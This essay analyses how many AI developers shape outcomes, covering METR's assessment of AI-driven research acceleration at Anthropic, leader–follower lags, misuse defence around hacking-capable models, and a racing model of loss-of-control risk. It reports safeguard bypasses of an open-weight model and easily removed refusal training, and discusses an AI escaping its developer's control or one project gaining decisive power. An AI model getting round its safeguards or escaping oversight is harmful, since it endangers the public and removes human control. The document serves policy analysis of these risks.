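The lag also takes time to change. For the first six months after the leader speeds up, the lag is six months in both of the last two rows, because the follower is still reaching scores that the leader passed at its old pace. An observer who measured the lag during those months couldn't tell whether the follower was keeping up.

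### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence that a leading developer has sped up comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, Anthropic let METR's staff examine its research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November. According to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

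METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3. It relied mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *前OpenAI研究员改口：超级AI研究员可能明年就来*, reports that the rise went from about 15 points a year to about 29. At those rates, a six-month lag has grown from about 7.5 points to about 14.5.

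The result depends on how one does the analysis. Other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR said the 1.4 figure might be lower because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do. Neither explanation settles how fast Anthropic's rivals are moving, and one would need to know that to judge whether its lead is growing.

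METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but called this estimate substantially uncertain. Other causes probably mattered more when the acceleration began in late 2025. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that METR was confident faster growth in training compute wasn't the explanation. He adds that METR lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models.

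The public can't check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is the hoarding of ideas that Kokotajlo described. The redactions suggest that Anthropic thinks it knows something about speeding up research that its rivals don't, although a company might be just as secretive about methods its rivals already have.

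Outsiders would also have had trouble detecting the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that there was one step up, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. Adding the latest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Anthropic's public account was more cautious than its private one. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

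Other evidence from inside the company is weaker. Anthropic says its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey, because the sample was small and people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up. The index at least measures what the models can do and doesn't depend on what employees believe about their own work.

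### Whether AI can direct research

If AI only speeds up coding, progress will eventually be limited by how quickly people decide what to try next. AI that can also choose good experiments could speed up progress much more, and a developer with better AI would then have an advantage in building the next generation.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models design experiments and draw conclusions on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The same coding agent ran all the experiments, so that programming skill wouldn't affect the comparison. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 experts. That efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

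If the trend holds, a developer whose AI is six months behind would learn about a quarter as much from each experiment as the leader. It would need about four times as much computing power to learn the same amount, and the Chinese followers probably have less computing power than the leaders. But eight tasks are a small sample, and choosing the next experiment on a problem that someone else has set is easier than deciding which problem is worth a year of work.

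Models did less well in later tests by METR. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, released new results on 20 November for tasks relevant to AI research. Some of these tasks take people far longer than those METR used before, and others require more judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities kept improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

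These results are compatible with TasteVal. An experiment usually shows whether an idea worked, so developers can train AI to choose good ideas, but nobody can automatically check whether a new evaluation is worth having. AI research involves both kinds of work, and the share that nobody can check automatically limits how much of the research AI can take over.

### The AI Futures forecast

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence within a year. The group also has a quantitative model that estimates how much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) a developer needs before AI can replace its programmers, and how much each step in automation then speeds up the next.

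Finding that threshold is the hard part. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) described a new way to do this in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They took the uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, subtracted one, and extrapolated from how quickly the remainder doubles. For example, an uplift of 1.5 leaves 0.5. If this doubles every six months, the uplift will be 2 after six months and 3 after a year.

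METR's assessment shocked the forecasters. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took it to mean that AI had sped up progress to 1.7 times its rate without AI. Counting 80% of the extra speed in METR's index gives a figure close to 1.7 (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). Even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of such a speedup by November 2026.

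They kept the model but discarded every simulated future that didn't match the new figure. In the rest, the median date for a "superhuman AI researcher" was February 2027. This is roughly when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. All the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

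Treating February 2027 as a firm date would be a mistake. Three months earlier, the model gave less than a 4% chance to what has since happened, so it is probably wrong somewhere, and selecting the few runs that matched doesn't fix the error. Lifland and his co-authors looked for the cause but reached no strong conclusion. Several of their other methods also rely on data from Anthropic, so the agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks.

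The group's view of the pace has also changed a lot within a year. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress was running at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*. They raised that figure to about 75% in July, and in November they thought that AI was speeding up research five months earlier than in the scenario. Other forecasters remain unconvinced. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

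The model forecasts when a leading company will reach each stage. To estimate how many companies will be close behind, one has to combine that forecast with how far the others lag. If it takes a year to get from automated coding to superintelligence, a developer six months behind will be halfway through when the leader finishes, and one nine months behind will be a quarter of the way through.

### What narrows a lead and what widens it

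Distillation narrows a lead because the follower can learn from the leader's answers without repeating all of its research. Sources disagree about how much it has helped Chinese developers. Reuters (2026), in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, quoted an unnamed American official who said Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, and Chinese officials have reportedly defended it as a standard technique. None of them estimated the size of its effect. An estimate might become possible if the Chinese lag grows as the American crackdown makes access harder, but tighter export controls could also widen the lag over the same period.

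Distillation has limits whichever side is right. It can bring a follower close to the model it learns from, but the follower needs its own research to surpass that model. Distillation also requires access to the model, so a follower can't distill one that the leader uses only internally.

Followers can also learn from published research, or from knowing that something is possible. OpenAI didn't publish the method behind o1-preview, but DeepSeek soon matched it and then published its own method, which helped other developers. Researchers who change jobs also take unpublished knowledge with them. These moves probably do more to keep American developers close to one another in capability than to help Chinese ones, since many of the American companies are around San Francisco and hire from each other.

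Falling costs help followers less than one might expect, because the leader's costs fall too and it can spend the savings on more research. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, someone who waits six months pays a little over a quarter of the original price. Many more people can then use what were recently the best abilities, which matters a great deal for misuse.

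Theft could quickly close the gap between a leading developer and its rivals. Lifland and his co-authors think China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model itself. Partly because of the risk of theft, Christiano wants developers to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect them. But a thief with a tenth of the leader's chips could run only about a tenth as many copies of a stolen model.

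Computing power is also the main thing that widens leads. It limits how many experiments a developer can run and, once AI does the research, how many AI researchers it can run. Unreleased models add to the advantage, because a developer can use them for months before its rivals can buy access or distil them. A model speeds up only its developer until the developer sells access, and then it speeds up rivals as well.

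The five large American developers are likely to stay fairly close together for now. They have computing power of the same order, they hire from the same pool of people, and most of them can build good research tools of their own. The Chinese developers are harder to judge. They have less computing power and may be losing access to American models, but nobody knows how much they could steal. This assessment would change if one company had an AI system that was much better at research and kept it to itself for half a year.

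### If organisations set the pace

All of this assumes that a lead in capability soon becomes a lead in power. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) doubt this in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. They take automated AI research seriously without assuming that it ends in superintelligence, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

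METR's latest results fit that last point. According to Newsroom America, Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised models fell short on open-ended tasks, and that much more work was needed to understand why. If he and his co-authors are right, a developer could be a year ahead and still have to wait for hospitals to change their procedures, courts to settle who is liable and armies to retrain their officers. Deployers and governments around the world make those decisions, so many actors would matter even if only one developer led.

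Their argument is less reassuring about AI companies. A company that builds AI can change its own research methods without waiting for anyone else, and Anthropic seems to have done so within about a year. An AI that broke into computer systems, or helped a small group seize power, also wouldn't need the rest of the economy to adopt it first. So the speed of organisational change could determine how quickly most of AI's economic effects arrive, but have little influence on AI's fastest and most dangerous effects.

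### Observations that should change the estimate

In 2027, readers could use the following observations to check whether several developers are likely to stay important, or only one or two. The cut-offs are rough.

| Observation | Several developers stay important | One or two pull away |
|---|---|---|
| Lag on private benchmarks, a year or more after the leader sped up | Steady or shorter | Longer by three months or more |
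| Assessments like METR's at other developers | Similar speedups | A large speedup at only one |
| Time that developers use their best models before release | Weeks | Six months or more |
| Lag of Chinese developers after they lose access to American models | Hardly changes | Grows steadily |
| AI's work on open-ended research | Still needs human direction | Useful without it |

We can already make the first observation. METR dates Anthropic's acceleration to October 2025, fourteen months ago. A follower that was six months behind then and never sped up would now be about ten months behind if the leader's pace had risen to 1.9 times its earlier rate, and about eight months behind if it had risen to 1.4 times. Followers trail by three to six months on public benchmarks, which suggests that they have sped up too. The lag on private benchmarks is eight to ten months, as expected if they hadn't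 sped up, although open models may have been that far behind on private tests all along.

Assessments at other developers would be more informative, because they would show whether Anthropic's speedup is specific to it or shared across the industry. They are also the hardest evidence to get. Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily, and a company that was pulling ahead of its rivals would have good reason not to let anyone publish how.

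## Working out who decides the outcome when the danger is misuse

Much of the work to prevent misuse happens outside the leading AI company. Developers decide who gets a dangerous model, software maintainers fix flaws, and hospitals and banks install the fixes. Whether one more careful actor changes the outcome depends on how these efforts combine.

### The total, the best effort and the weakest effort

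The economist Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described three ways in which people's efforts can combine to produce a public good, which benefits everyone regardless of who provides it. The outcome can depend on the total effort, on only the best effort, or on only the weakest. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied this to computer security and illustrated it with a city's defences. If the city has one wall whose strength depends on the builders' combined work, its safety depends on their total effort. If attackers can climb over the wall at its lowest point, safety depends on the laziest builder. If there are several walls and only the highest one matters, safety depends on the best builder.

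In Varian's model, each contributor gains a value v if the system holds and pays c per unit of effort. It adds effort until another unit would cost more than it brings in. Suppose the chance of the system holding is 1 − e^(−x), where x is the effort that counts. A contributor working alone then stops when the chance reaches 1 − c/v. A developer with a lot to lose, whose v is 20 times its c, stops at 95%, while one with little to lose, whose v is twice its c, stops at 50%. If the total or the best effort counts, the first developer does all the work and the system holds 95% of the time. If the weakest effort counts, the chance can't go above 50%, and the first developer gains nothing by doing more than the second.

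Adding contributors makes the system more reliable when reliability depends on their total effort, because a newcomer may have more to gain than anyone else. It makes the system less reliable when reliability depends on the weakest effort, because a newcomer may have the least to gain.

Hirshleifer found that people are less tempted to leave the work to others when the weakest effort determines the outcome, because each of them knows that their own carelessness would ruin the result. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) confirmed this. But this effect probably helps less with AI, because a developer that publishes a dangerous model gets the customers and the attention, while most of the harm falls on strangers.

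Varian's remedy for the weakest-effort case is a legal standard of care. If the system fails, only those who fell below the standard have to pay. This gives a careless party a reason to meet it, but only if a court can make that party pay.

### Why restriction and defence work differently

While only one developer has a dangerous capability, that developer decides who can use it. Once several have it, a person who wants to misuse it needs only the least restrictive developer. If one of the models is open-weight, there may be hardly any restrictions left. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, explains why in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The developer of an open-weight model can't monitor its users, ban them or withdraw the model, and people can often easily undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests.

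Tests of recent models fit this. AISI found that safeguards barely interfered when it tested open-weight models on hacking tasks. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The same techniques never worked on Anthropic's own safeguarded models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but AISI doesn't, and AISI's results for the previous GLM model support the same conclusion.

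The weakest effort counts only among models good enough to do the harm, so a careless developer whose model can't do it doesn't matter yet. Restrictions on the best closed models still limit access to whatever those models can do that the best open-weight model can't.

One more careful defender generally helps even if others are careless, which may not be true of one more careful developer. The best effort is enough to find a flaw in a program that millions of people use, because one researcher can report it and the maintainers can fix it for everyone. Installing the fix depends on the total effort. Each hospital that updates its computers means one fewer victim, even if the hospital across town does nothing. There are exceptions, such as a company whose network is only as safe as its most careless supplier.

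Before any of these models existed, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that controlling which AI systems people build and how those systems spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. They concluded that society also has to adapt.

### Ten developers at 2 percent

Suppose each developer has a 2% chance in a given year of releasing something that leads to serious misuse, and that these chances are independent. With n developers, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.98^n, which is 5.9% for three developers and 18.3% for ten.

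One careless developer can add more risk than many careful ones combined. If nine developers each have a 2% chance of a serious release and a tenth has a 20% chance, the chance of at least one serious release is 33.3%. Making the nine perfectly safe would reduce it to 20%, while getting the tenth down to 2% would reduce it to 18.3%.

The chances aren't really independent. Many developers rent from the same few cloud companies and use similar methods to make their models refuse harmful requests, so one theft or one flaw could affect several of them. Suppose half of each developer's 2% comes from a single flaw that all ten share. The chance of at least one serious release is then about 10.5% instead of 18.3%, but there is a 1% chance that all ten fail together, which would almost never happen if they were independent. Shared suppliers therefore make a serious release less likely, but more likely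 to involve many developers at once. They also let the supplier, or the government that regulates it, reduce the risk at all ten developers at the same time.

Developers also affect each other's risk through copying. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suspected Z.ai of distilling GLM-5.2 from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai didn't respond to a request for comment. If the researchers were right, Z.ai's chance of releasing a dangerous model depends partly on what OpenAI and Anthropic sell and how well they detect copying. Making the leader safer would then also make the follower less capable, so the leader would matter more than you'd expect from its own 2%.

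### The defenders' window

The defenders' window is the time between when a capability first appears in a restricted model and when it becomes widely available. During this time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and may be able to use the capability themselves.

Anthropic created such a window on 7 April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model much better at hacking than earlier ones, and said it didn't plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, were to use it for defence, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. The model had already found thousands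 of serious flaws, including one that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for strong security.

By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and the slow part was now verifying, reporting and fixing them. This leaves less of the window for finding flaws that can still be fixed in time. If the window lasts five months, maintainers need two months to fix a flaw and users need another two to install the fix, only flaws found in the first month are closed in time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a finding from October 2026 that AI has made the delay between publishing a fix and getting it to users more dangerous.

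People disagreed about how big a jump Mythos Preview was. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can exploit flaws. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some of the early scepticism came from tests of an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

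The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. At 21 large organisations, recorded serious flaws were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic's credits had also paid for much more searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a widely used data-transfer program that other AI tools had already checked. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage probably came mainly from raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious. This still saves defenders a lot of work, because checking reports takes them so long.

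On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including power, water and healthcare companies (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. The first arrived sooner. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai warned on 14 August that GLM-5.3 was very good at finding and exploiting flaws, and said it would therefore hold back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened its controls. By the end of September, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic had written that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". If Z.ai kept to its schedule, the window lasted just under five months.

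Other estimates of how far open-weight models lag in cybersecurity are similar. AISI put the lag at 4 to 7 months in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) used Epoch's cybersecurity index in October and found that GLM-5.3 led the open-weight models. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Moonshot's model had matched Anthropic's on three new simulated networks. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June and Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, again about five months later. AISI thinks the gap has stayed broadly the same while openly available models have become more capable.

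The copies can also be much cheaper. Running one long AISI test cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, although V4-Pro didn't get as far.

It is harder to tell how much damage has followed. In May, a month after the launch, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that the worst predictions looked exaggerated. Only selected organisations had the model then, so the absence of a disaster was weak evidence about what would happen once everyone had a model like it. In October, so many critical flaws were disclosed that people called the month "Black October". The disclosures led Nathan Lambert, a longtime supporter of open models, to ask in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) whether he had misjudged the danger. He also saw signs of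 "the system working", since more people and money were going into repairs. The disclosures weren't themselves attacks, and one would expect many of them if defenders were using their time well.

### Moonshot's filtered model

Open-weight developers can decide what a model learns, even though they can't supervise its users. When Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it said it had removed hacking-related material from the training data and exercises while keeping the model's general coding skills.

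*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results of Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The filtering doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the new model is K3 with much more training in hundreds of areas, so most of the gain in hacking probably came from general improvement at programming. A developer that wants to sell a model that programs well can't easily avoid such gains. AISI's finding that the filtered model matched Mythos 5 also suggests that filtering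 delays the spread of hacking ability by weeks or months at most.

Moonshot's stated aim was "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). On Moonshot's own test, the uncut model would have beaten DeepSeek's, but the released one didn't. This restraint is real, but it depends on what rivals release. If DeepSeek published a model that solved 92% of the tasks, Moonshot could release its uncut model, which solved 90.5%, without breaking its rule. One developer's release can therefore make the next one more likely, which is another reason the 2% chances aren't independent.

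### Biological misuse

Measuring how much AI helps is harder in biology. The usual term for how much better people do with an AI model than without it is "uplift". Companies can measure uplift directly for part of a task by giving the model to some volunteers and not to others. They can also test what the model knows and infer how much it would help a beginner.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner notes that leading companies have begun to run uplift trials. She also quotes OpenAI's statement that several biology evaluations of Deep Research, an early 2025 tool, indicated that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. She concluded from this that the defenders' window for that ability had already opened. Models have improved a great deal since then, which strengthens her case, but her conclusion is still an inference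 from tests of the model.

Neither method measures the chance of a completed attack, as Kapoor and Narayanan stress in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. Besides information, an attacker needs materials, specialised equipment and skills that people learn only by practice. A model that answers every question correctly removes one of several obstacles, and nobody can run an experiment to see how often people would overcome the others.

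Tests of hacking can be much more realistic. AISI lets models attempt entire attacks on simulated networks, although these networks have no active defenders. AISI's estimates of the lag apply only to hacking, and it warns against drawing conclusions from them about other abilities.

Governments can also take advantage of the physical obstacles. Companies that make DNA to order can check their customers' identities and what they order. But a customer refused by nine companies can go to a tenth, so the protection depends on the company that screens least. Voluntary screening by the largest companies therefore achieves much less than a rule that covers every company able to fill the order, and any country with such a company matters.

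### Restriction or resilience

Toner accepts that AI could make catastrophic attacks easier and that some people would attempt them, but she rejects the conclusion that governments must keep dangerous models out of most people's hands indefinitely. She argues that controlling the frontier is easier than controlling a fixed level of ability. The best model at any time needs enormous computing power, so a government can keep track of the few companies able to build it. But the cost of any given ability falls quickly after someone first achieves it, so to keep that ability away from everyone, a government would have to watch more and more people with smaller and smaller computers.

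She compares this to a world in which making a nuclear bomb took less uranium every year. At first, inspectors could watch a few large facilities, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium.

Toner therefore calls the gap between the best models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer", and wants governments to use it to prepare. For cybersecurity, she suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure, putting the best AI into defensive software before attackers have it, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. Her biological examples include screening DNA orders, developing vaccines and drugs that work against many pathogens, stockpiling protective equipment and detecting outbreaks earlier. She says she isn't an expert in either field and offers these only as a sketch. Kapoor and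 Narayanan also suggest extending rewards for reporting flaws beyond technology companies' products, and using AI to help test the security of schools, hospitals and small government offices.

She accepts some restriction. Holding back new models for a while lengthens the buffer, and so does forecasting dangerous abilities earlier. Kapoor and Narayanan also accept some delay, but think it gains a few months at most. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, goes further and calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". The lag figures support the view that restriction gains months, but Uren's conclusion doesn't follow from them, because five months was long enough for a few dozen organisations to find 10,000 serious flaws.

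The main objection to relying on resilience is that defenders are slow. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI points out that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, but a hospital can't. He was responding to Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, which had used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. A technology company with good engineers can build a defence with an open model within days, but few hospitals have such engineers.

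Toner concedes much of this. She expects her approach to work poorly if AI advances very fast, if several new threats arrive together, or if someone finds a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. The acceleration at Anthropic makes very fast progress more likely. If followers speed up too, the lag shrinks, but hospitals still take just as long to update their systems.

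Kapoor and Narayanan raise a political difficulty with their own proposal. Resilience needs legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, and the US government has a poor record on these. Restricting a few companies takes one decision by the president and puts the burden on firms that voters already distrust. They still prefer resilience, because a single advance that makes models cheaper to train could undo a policy that relies on restriction alone.

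Restriction seems worth its drawbacks when it is brief and someone is using the time to make repairs, because a six-month delay without repairs only postpones the harm.

### Who gains importance

The table below applies Hirshleifer's rules to the main measures against misuse. Several measures fit a mixture of rules, so the table lists the one that fits best.

| Measure | Effort that counts | Actors that matter most |
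|---|---|---|
| Restricting a new capability | The leader's at first, then the weakest | The leader, then the least careful developer with a comparable model |
| Refusing to host a dangerous open model | The weakest | Cloud and hosting companies |
| Screening DNA orders | The weakest | DNA-synthesis firms and the governments that regulate them |
| Finding flaws in shared software | The best | Software maintainers, security researchers, and developers that give them access |
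| Installing fixes | The total | Hospitals, banks, utilities and public agencies |
| Developing vaccines and treatments | The best | Any state or company able to do it |

Open-weight developers gain the most influence, because a company five months behind the leader decides when everyone gets the abilities the leader had five months earlier. The company in that position keeps changing. In June, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ranked Z.ai's GLM-5.2 as the open-weight model most capable at hacking, then found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had overtaken it. Z.ai retook the lead with GLM-5.3, but AISI's December result favours Moonshot again. Persuading only one of the two companies would therefore achieve little.

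The Chinese government has authority over both. In October it proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of AI tools for finding software flaws, according to AsiaOne. If the final rules treat publishing a model's weights as an export, they could do more to limit the spread of hacking ability than anything Western governments can require of their own developers. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models reportedly leaves out open ones, as The Next Web notes, so it misses the developers who make the least effort. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* describes a dialogue in which American and Chinese experts discussed whether their governments could cooperate against misuse by terrorists and criminals. Both governments would suffer from such misuse, so this is a more promising subject for cooperation than the race for the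 best model.

Hosting companies have temporary influence over who can use the largest open models. Kimi K3.1 Pro has nearly 3 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they take up about 1.5 terabytes, the memory of about nineteen H100 chips. Most people who want to use the model will have to rent those chips or buy access from a host. But Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a home computer match the best models within a year or less. If that still holds, hosts can limit access to an ability from about the fifth month after it first appears until about the twelfth.

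The few software maintainers who look after a widely used program can protect millions of users, including those in countries that have no AI industry. Helping them is also cheap. Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source organisations, a twenty-fifth of what it committed in credits, and a medium-sized government could easily match that donation. Funding maintainers might do more good than funding further searches for vulnerabilities, because repairs are now the slow part.

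### What middle powers have done since Mythos

Middle powers have so far mostly issued warnings and tested models. Officials in several countries met banks to discuss the risks in the weeks after the launch, according to Insurance Journal. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, called on organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Britain's AISI has also produced some of the best public evidence on the lag, and the country's National Cyber Security Centre has urged organisations to get basic security right and use AI in their defences. Middle powers have also negotiated with American companies and officials over access to restricted models.

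States can also repair computers within their borders without any AI company's help. In the same week as the Five Eyes warning, Canada's main intelligence service obtained a court warrant to remove malware from Canadian servers, home routers and smart devices. Dutch police had just cleaned 14,971 websites as part of an international operation against cybercriminals. Neither was a response to Mythos, and Uren notes that criminal services often return within months of such operations. But the benefit depends on the total number of machines cleaned, so each one helps even if other countries do nothing.

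Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) concludes from earlier cyber crises that middle powers are stronger together than apart. This is most convincing for finding flaws, where ten countries that search the same software separately waste most of their effort, and for DNA screening, where one country without rules weakens everyone else's. It is less convincing for installing fixes, because Portugal can pay for its hospitals to update their computers whether or not Spain does the same, and regardless of what Moonshot releases next.

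## Working out who decides the outcome when the danger is loss of control or competition

Middle powers can protect themselves against misuse by updating hospital computers and funding software maintainers, regardless of what AI companies do. They have fewer ways to protect themselves from an AI system that its own developer can't control, so developers' decisions matter more for loss of control than for misuse. How many developers matter depends mostly on whether the first very capable system determines the outcome for everyone.

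### When the first system settles everything

Takeoff could be so fast that one developer gains a decisive strategic advantage. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers this case in *AGI and World Government*. After a large enough intelligence explosion, the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do most intellectual work about as well as people, might become a de facto world government. The developer's leaders, or the government that controls them, would then decide what happens next, unless the developer doesn't control its system, in which case no human would decide.

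The leader's care is then almost all that matters. Rivals affect the outcome only beforehand, by giving the leader a reason to hurry.

This changes if several developers reach the same level within a few months. Suppose the leader has a 5% chance of losing control of its system, and a follower six months behind has a 30% chance. If the first system prevents the second from running, the total risk is 5%. If both run and the chances are independent, the chance that at least one developer loses control is 33.5%. Halving the leader's risk would reduce this only to 31.8%, while halving the follower's would reduce it to 19.3%. The first system might help people contain the second, which would make the follower less important, but they would have only six months to prepare.

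### The racing model

Rivals can also make the leader itself less careful. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model of this for the case where the first AI decides everything. It has four variables:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and μ (the Greek letter mu), with every value equally likely.
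- *s* is the safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity, or how much each team minds another team's success, from 0 to 1.

The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, where *c* is its skill and *s* is its level of precaution. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, so a team with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. μ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. Dropping every precaution adds one point to a team's score, which equals the whole range of skill if μ is 1 but a fifth of it if μ is 5.

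Suppose two teams have μ = 1 and *e* = 1, and neither knows how capable it or its rival is. Both start at a safety level of 0.8. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, or 0.8, so this raises its expected payoff by 0.008. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases a disaster is now one percentage point more likely, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The team therefore gains 0.003 on balance by cutting safety, and its rival has the same incentive.

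As safety falls, winning becomes less valuable because the winner's AI is more likely to fail. At *s* = 0.5, the gain from another cut equals the loss, so both teams stop, and the risk of disaster is 50%. With five teams, each would win only a fifth of the time without the cut, so the loss from a cut is 0.002 and they keep cutting until *s* is 0.2, where the risk is 80%. In general, the teams stop at *s* = μ/(*en*), or at complete safety if that number is above 1.

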